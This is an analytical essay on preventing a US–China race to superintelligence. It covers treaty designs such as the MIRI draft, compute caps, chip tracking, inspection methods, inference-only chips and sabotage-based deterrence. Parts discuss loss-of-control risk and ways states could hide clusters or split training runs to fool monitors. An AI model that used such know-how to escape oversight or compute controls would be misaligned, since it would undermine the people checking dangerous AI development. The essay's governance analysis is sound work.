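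The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, and they note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, and states would have less reason to race or to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

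If the race is a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is already racing can start it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

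This evidence is far from conclusive. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan isn't a national project, but companies are doing most of the racing in America too. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "in public", and a secret project would look much the same from outside. Their most useful point, which holds either way, is that if Beijing comes to believe that Washington is racing, it may feel compelled to join in, and Washington will then appear to have been right.

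### When defeat seems worse than the risk

Katzke and Futerman describe a government that their own argument might not persuade. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States goes ahead because holding back looks twice as dangerous.

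They reply that once the other dangers of a race are included, both countries would prefer that neither built it, and the task is to convince each that the other will hold back. In their example, trust would have to reduce the 20% to less than 10%. But if the president's advisers put the risk of losing control at 1%, the same reasoning would require 99% confidence in China's restraint, which no intelligence agency is likely to provide.

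The leader in this example both fears defeat and plays down the risk, and these have different effects in the two-state game. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so that being beaten counts as −100 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs in its rival rises from 64% to 78% at p = 0.3, and from 29% to 45% at p = 0.5. Trust is then harder to achieve, but the states still have a reason to want it. The stag hunt still begins at p = 0.2, because a state won't be beaten if its rival holds back.

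Believing that the risk is small removes the incentive for restraint. At p = 0.05, a state facing a restrained rival can expect 90 if it races and 60 if it holds back, so it does better by racing even if it is sure of the rival's good intentions. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, expresses this view, since it implies that somebody will win.

Some leaders might race even if they thought the risk was large. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three feared that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

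During the Second World War, scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The physicists went ahead with the test after calculations persuaded them that the atmosphere would not ignite. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so a leader who wants a low estimate of the risk can find an expert who will give one.

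Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries'. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years, which favours policies that produce quick results. Katzke and Futerman consider the concentration of power a danger, but a leader who expects to hold that power may not see it that way.

Even so, an optimistic leader has a reason to want an agreement. At p = 0.05, a joint race is worth 42.5 to each state and joint restraint is worth 60. But either state could gain 30 by cheating while its rival kept its word. To deter cheating, the expected penalty would have to exceed 30, so if cheats had an even chance of being caught, the penalty itself would have to exceed 60.

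## What could states agree to, and how would they check?

An agreement deters cheating only if the parties have a good chance of detecting it. People who design AI agreements therefore put much of their effort into rules that outsiders can check. Stricter rules are sometimes easier to check than milder ones.

One of the strictest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt on developing more capable general AI systems until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the plan would work technically if states adopted it then, but they admitted that the political will did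 not exist.

### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two powers would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

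The limits on training use FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

This ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively, and neither was the most capable model at the time. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

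To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips for data centres), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It allows specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

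Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could act to disrupt the project. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher included destroying infrastructure among the possible measures. For states outside the agreement, the main tool would be export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

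Sanctions might work too slowly, because they usually take months or years to have an effect, and a state that already had the chips might need much less time to train a model. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They rejected this plan because it would also end the safe use of today's AI, and they hoped that good verification and firm enforcement would make up for the shorter warning under the plan they chose.

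Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the draft agreement's restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of success lasting years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring would build the superintelligence. These conditions are reasonable, but deciding whether they have been met takes judgement. A government that trusted its own alignment researchers could declare the problem solved while its rival disagreed. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders might fear a secret project so much that they would abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

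### Milder agreements

States could start with a limited agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei ranked several options by difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, though Amodei argued that a country would give up relatively little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

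A reporting agreement, under which states declared their large data centres and training runs, would require even less of states than tests. A staged version of MIRI's own plan begins with transparency and confidence-building. Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get permission before a run starts, as in the middle band of the MIRI draft. It works only if the regulator can tell in advance which runs are dangerous, but Scher and colleagues say nobody has a reliable way to do this.

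Another possibility is to pause only after a warning sign. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain kinds of work. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. They all resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme is attractive because nobody gives up anything until there is evidence of danger. But the dangerous model already exists by then, and someone might steal it. A developer also has a reason not to look hard for a capability that would halt its own work.

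A slowdown might not need an international agreement at first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, favour starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later. They argue that slowing the American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. The second estimate is more speculative because it describes a hypothetical situation.

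The AI Futures Project's own plan for the two countries, "AI 2040: Plan A", is stricter than any of these but milder than MIRI's. Semafor reports that it aims for a temporary pause while the industry develops the means to continue safely. In the scenario, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

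| Design | What the parties give up | What they need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Secrecy about large runs and data centres | That the declarations are complete |
| Licensing, or tests before release | The freedom to train or release without approval | That nobody avoids the process and that the tests work |
| Speed limit | Some of the pace of self-improvement | How fast AI is improving inside each company |
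| Capability trigger | Related work, after a model fails a test | That developers test honestly and report failures |
| Plan A | Progress beyond top human experts, 2035 to 2040 | Declared compute, training sites and research |
| MIRI draft | Large new training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Nearly all AI chips, and the relevant researchers |

A mild rule can be harder to verify than a strict one. If an agreement bans all large training runs, inspectors only have to establish that chips are not being used for them. If it limits the speed of AI progress instead, inspectors have to measure progress inside a company. METR did this at Anthropic, but much of the evidence in its report was redacted, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept such a report.

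*Agreements Have a Clock* identifies another problem with any pause that lets countries keep accumulating chips. The frontier stays where it is, but the more chips a country has, the sooner it can reach and pass that frontier if it cheats. Suppose a secret advance would take a year at the start of the pause and each side's compute doubles annually. After five years, the same work would take about 11 days (365 / 2^5). The paper argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The agreement would therefore become far less stable over those five years even if inspectors found no violations.

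### How small could a violation be?

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision commonly used for training. A well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that speed, 1,000 chips take about 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The last column of the table assumes 1.4 kilowatts a chip, which includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

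| H100s | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 100 | 290 days | 140 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 megawatts |

The limit of 16 chips looks sensible on this basis, because a secret run would have to last five years. But 63 such clusters would hold about 1,000 chips in total, and could finish in a month if they worked together without losing speed. At present they would lose a lot of speed, because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

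Better algorithms would weaken this cap, as they would any fixed limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same compute would do 27 times as much after three years (3^3), and the coalition would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to keep its original effect.

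The estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Its uncertainty range corresponds to gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the gain over three years could be between 6 and 150 times. The data predate most of the help that AI now gives to AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the current rate may be higher. A pause would tend to lower the rate, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and would have fewer to use.

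Small clusters become much more important at these rates. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. After three years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, that would be equivalent to about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the original efficiency, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. The owner would have broken the rule on unapproved training but would never have had enough chips to require monitoring. This is the best argument for the MIRI draft's unpopular ban on research, because without a ban the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers.

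### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track, because very few companies can make them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML produces about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. The machines need mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A single machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, so a buyer could hardly take delivery in secret.

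Later stages of production are concentrated too. Makers of AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026). Inspectors could therefore learn more from memory and packaging plants than from processor factories, which mostly make chips for phones and other products. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that monitors could tell AI chips from ordinary ones and let production of the ordinary ones continue.

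China is the main exception to this control. It has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own, though it still depends on foreign components. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next generation of models on chips it designed itself. American export controls encourage such efforts by making foreign chips harder to get. The controls may slow Chinese AI now but also make the supply chain harder to monitor under a future agreement.

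Knowing who bought a chip isn't enough to know who uses it. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 Washington responded by requiring data centres to get a licence before renting more than a certain amount of it to Chinese clients.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for export controls but expect them to help with international agreements too. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't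 be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. The method works only if nobody can remove a secret key from the chip, and an owner can avoid the check by disconnecting the chip.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The MIRI draft would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and inspections at short notice. It would require a search for old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because an unmonitored stock large enough to train a dangerous model would still be large enough after the rest of the world had bought more.

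Hidden sites are therefore the most serious objection to this approach. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would need power lines and cooling that satellites can photograph. But the 1,000 chips that could break the MIRI limit in a month would use only about as much electricity as a large office building. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises a 2026 paper on detecting hidden chips, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though active concealment may raise this number. According to the paper, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

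This falls far short of what the MIRI draft requires. A hidden site with just under 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days and more than 100 times as much in a year. Satellites and electricity records could help expose a secret attempt to overtake the largest AI companies, but they could not enforce the draft's ceiling. Enforcing it would depend on the count of existing chips and on people willing to report a secret project.

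Developers may also stop needing one large site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules through hardware. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari found that spreading a training run over several data centres or countries undermines the assumption that it will show up as one large use of power. The same applies to running models, because many small sites could together do the work of a large one without any of them attracting attention.

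### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a model that already exists. Training repeatedly changes the model's weights, and the chips have to exchange large amounts of data about those changes. Inference doesn't change the weights and usually needs less communication between chips. Ansari thinks inspectors can tell the two apart now but may lose this ability as methods change.

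Inspectors can detect cheating by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips for inference and secretly uses 1,000 of them for training. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one used for training (1 − 0.99^300). If only 100 chips are used for training, inspectors need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the operator can't hide the secret training when inspectors arrive, so inspectors have to choose chips unpredictably and check work the chips have already done.

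Governments could also make the hardware bad at training. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, from a related draft treaty, would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two other measures:

- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which destroys a partly trained model before anyone can copy it out in full.
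- Inspectors repeat some of the declared computations and compare the results. If the outputs match, the operator has little room to hide other data in them. The aim is to cut the capacity for smuggling to below 0.01%.

The article's author guesses that any one of these restrictions would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it unless AI greatly accelerated their research. That exception is a large one, given what METR found the same autumn. Governments would also need about a year to put the measures in place, and the author knew of no prototype that met the required standard.

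*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that an agreement could fail merely because one side thinks the other has probably found a way to fool the monitors. The parties could then demand to see everything the chips compute or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it. *Article VII* requires the chips to be switched off whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance another way. Switching them off is the most convincing check available, but also the most expensive, because owners would lose all the income from running existing models.

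The same trade-off applies to secrets, because an inspector with full access to a data centre might learn military secrets, see customers' data or steal a model's weights. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information but consider this better than an unrestricted race. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually replace some physical inspections. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the hardware. The two sides could reduce the exposure by repeating computations on a jointly built machine that reports only whether the results match. An inspector can confirm that a switched-off chip has no power without learning anything about the model it used to run.

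### Watching the researchers

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an idea for a better algorithm can be written in a notebook. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons to ban this kind. Steady progress in algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on compute. A sudden advance could do so with little warning. For example, the transformer, the design used in today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than the present one.

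They think such a ban could be enforced because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments could interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

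Whistleblowers are a better safeguard against large projects than small ones. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Where informers face prison or worse, each person's chance of reporting might be only 0.1% per year, which would lower the chance of exposure for the 200-person project to 18%. AI that can do research reduces the number of people a project needs, so whistleblowing is likely to become a weaker safeguard as projects become more dangerous.

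*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that reviewing the methods used on monitored chips can't prevent progress in secret data centres. It adds that if a model were capable of forbidden research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training. Running such a model takes relatively few chips, so the check would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

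The 2025 MIRI draft called for states to stop before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, to avoid the more invasive checks on use that controlling such a system would require. Anthropic's models may already have passed that point. If so, an agreement signed now would need stricter monitoring than the draft proposed.

| Method | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
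|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Where new chips go | Records exist; nobody has used them for a full count of existing chips |
| Location and customer checks | Roughly where a declared chip is, and who rents it | Governments could introduce several within about a year |
| Visits to data centres | The number of declared chips, and whether they are on | Possible now if states grant access |
| Satellites and electricity records | The existence of large undeclared sites | Usable now; weak below about 10,000 H100s |
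| Checks on computation | Whether declared chips are training | Needs development and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Familiar from other fields; untried for an AI agreement |

### Chips that can't train

A newer proposal would put the limit in the chips themselves. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Fithian and Holliday also explained it in an interview with Nautilus and in a Mint article with the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. The pause might last ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be sure the other is doing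 so, but not that they trust each other.

Inference-only chips are possible because training needs operations that inference doesn't. During training, the computer works backwards from each error to find how every weight contributed to it, then changes the weights. An inference-only chip restricts those operations and does the others efficiently. Designers can go further and build one model's weights permanently into the silicon, as the company Taalas already does. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that Taalas's chips produce about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip. The company's first chip holds a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, according to a report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). Frontier models are far larger, and nobody has publicly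 shown that the method works at that scale. AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, bought Taalas in August 2026.

Few customers want a chip that is tied to one model when a better model will appear in a few months. A pause would remove this drawback. It would also give buyers a reason to support continuing it, because their chips would lose value as soon as new models appeared. And because no new training chips would be made, the growth in compute that *Agreements Have a Clock* warns about would mostly stop.

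The difficulty is the chips that already exist. Inference-only chips would take time to produce, and meanwhile governments would have to register the old ones and make sure they weren't used for training. Fithian told Nautilus that this is feasible because expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, if only to claim the deduction. This is a good argument about private companies, but a government that wanted to hide chips from a rival could falsify its own records. The article in Mint concedes that states might be unable to sustain a pause without a complete enough census of existing chips.

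The danger left after a chip census would depend less on the percentage of chips found than on who has the rest and whether they could bring them together. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and a census finds 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, which would have cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price. Fithian says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. A state that held all the missing chips might therefore be able to train something comparable, but thousands of owners with a few chips each would pose little immediate danger.

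Fithian's main answer is that cheating would have to be enormous to matter. An evader would need a fleet about as large as the one that trained Astra, and have to pretend for months that the fleet was doing something else. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. His argument is persuasive for the first year or so of a pause. Mint itself says that the later years depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

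At H100 speeds, 100,000 chips running for five months perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the real total for Astra was probably higher because newer chips are faster. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the size that outsiders might fail to notice, would initially need four years to do the same work. The next table shows how long it would take for better algorithms to let that site finish within one year.

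| Yearly gain in training efficiency | A model equal to Astra | A model worth ten times Astra's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.8 times | 2.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 5.3 times | 10 months | 2.2 years |

The right-hand column is the fairer test, because a copy of Astra would give a cheat little advantage in a world that already had Astra. Even by that test, if efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, the pause would be safe from a site of this size for only a little over three years. For it to last ten, efficiency gains would have to slow to about 1.4 times a year. This rough calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate and that the hidden chips all keep working, though some would fail.

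Gains would probably slow if most researchers lost access to training chips. Mint would allow some research to continue in "scientific preserves", where an international body would supervise training-capable chips and the work would be open to inspection. But inference-only chips would still run today's best models, which can already help design better algorithms. Holliday suggests making chips that run only approved models. For the pause to last a decade, regulators would probably also have to stop those models from working on AI research, which again raises the problem of verifying what people use a model for.

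## Could threats or a decisive lead replace agreement?

Every agreement described so far requires rivals to let each other inspect their AI industries. Some strategists think states could restrain each other without signing anything, because each can sabotage the other's projects. Others want one country to get so far ahead that it can proceed carefully and dictate terms to the rest.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

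*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the first idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to try to disable a rival's project before it is finished, for fear that the rival will lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. If all the major powers expected this, none would openly try for AI dominance.

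The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human researchers. A state that detected one would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down.

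In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat already exists because frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. The strategy adds rules to make this situation less dangerous. States would say which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres away from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panic, and gradually accept inspections. MAIM would have to last only some years, until a more stable system replaced it.

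The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, and MAIM works by getting in first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why retaliation wouldn't do the job. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch and disarms the enemy with probability π. Success brings a prize V, and failure brings retaliation that does damage D. Striking pays only if

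πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize has to exceed about 122 if the strike is 90% likely to work, but 9,100 if it is only 10% likely. It therefore takes a very large prize to tempt anyone into attacking an enemy whose weapons can survive a first strike. The paper's model of an AI race has no such protection, because the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser can't retaliate. If the winner's system goes wrong, a state that held back suffers the same ruin. Any threat therefore has to take effect before the system is finished.

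### Seeing the line crossed

A threat deters only if the state making it can tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of the plan. AI companies hand research over to AI gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. At Anthropic, for example, AI had sped up the work considerably by October 2026, but people still did important parts of it, so by a strict reading of "fully autonomous" the company had not crossed the line. A Chinese analyst would have had trouble deciding when to become alarmed. The public also learned of the speed-up only because Anthropic had let METR see its data.

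Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would mostly count chips and data centres, which are poor guides to advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also worries that China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.

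False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of making a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency detects 90% of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. The agency would then raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 4.75%, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. Even if it raised false alarms in only 1% of years without a bid, about one alarm in six would still be false.

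Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They are right that a vague line can deter, but the comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is. An AI company could approach a recursion just by improving its tools, whereas blacking out a country's power grid is not part of any normal business.

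MIRI notes that some people find it plausible that AI recursively improving itself could advance too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this process taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. If it proved too fast, states could use inspections to enforce a limit at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI had already objected that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat, and needs the threat to obtain the inspections. Ordinary espionage could solve this problem if it was good enough at the start to show when a threat was needed. China's might be, given how lax security is at American laboratories. Arnold expects American spies to have a harder time in China, but this matters less while the United States is ahead.

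### Carrying out the threat

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one made before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could also move training to another site after losing one, spread it over many, or put it underground. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

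A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that these changes would weaken MAIM and argues that states should prevent them, for example by agreeing to keep their computing power centralised. That might work, but it would be an arms control agreement and would need most of the verification that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

Delay may be enough for some purposes, though. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by seven months erases the lead, and the rival no longer faces imminent domination. MIRI reports that in several tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. In a world like that, sabotage would crudely limit the pace of development without a negotiated agreement, but the two governments would be attacking each other indefinitely.

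Wildeford and Delaney worry more that a state might not dare to carry out the threat. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative than a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. But if they did attack, Washington might escalate further. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

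Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that MAIM makes it more manageable by replacing improvised attacks with understood steps. They are right that a state afraid of being dominated may attack whether or not anyone has written a doctrine. Karl Mueller similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fear of a disarming strike designed by AI could start a war even if such a strike is unrealistic. But a public doctrine of sabotage could add to that fear, and it gives companies and governments a good reason to hide their work.

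Calling MAIM the default also raises MIRI's question from April 2025 of why states weren't already threatening each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. They may not yet believe superintelligence is close, or they may not see it as decisive. Mazarr thinks it will arrive through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment at which a rival faces defeat, and he believes Chinese officials think much the same. If so, MAIM may have little effect until very late, when there is least time to agree on its rules.

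### Making compliance worthwhile

A threat may fail even if it is certain to be carried out effectively, if the target would be no better off giving in. The RAND critics observed that a state that halts its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, since both lose the project.

Suppose a state values success at 100 and losing the project at 0, and rivals' sabotage works 90% of the time. A bid for superintelligence is then worth 10 on average, so the state will try if compliance is worth nothing. To stop it, rivals must either make compliance worth more than 10 or add a punishment of more than about 11 whenever sabotage succeeds. If sabotage works only half the time, compliance must be worth more than 50 or the punishment must exceed 100. MIRI notes that this kind of punishment, aimed at things other than the AI project, is more likely to get out of control than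 blocking the project.

For threats to work, complying also has to keep a state safe. A state that holds back may still be attacked if its rival misreads a new data centre, and under MAIM it is supposed to leave its data centres fairly easy to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing talks and transparency to reduce mistakes. They add that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, deterrence would have failed, but they say its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

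Mazarr would reverse the strategy by having the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and disperse, conceal and harden their own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly favour making the AI industry resilient, in the hope of deterring conflict without holding back American technology. This deals better with the fear of a surprise attack. But rivals also can't stop a project that can survive sabotage, and concealing data centres would prevent the inspections on which any later agreement would depend. Which approach is safer depends a good deal on whether the greater danger is an attack on AI projects or what those projects produce.

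### A decisive lead

The case for a decisive lead is that someone must be careful in the final stage of the race, and only a country well ahead of its rivals would have the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most attractive version of this case in a 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, advance quickly and keep the best chips from its adversaries. It would then use its military advantage as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its rivals found it better to join than to compete. With nobody close behind, the coalition could test its systems properly, and it would negotiate from strength.

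This strategy has an advantage over a treaty because it can begin without China's consent. Besides promising to hold back, the leader could also offer medicine, computing power or security guarantees with only a modest sacrifice.

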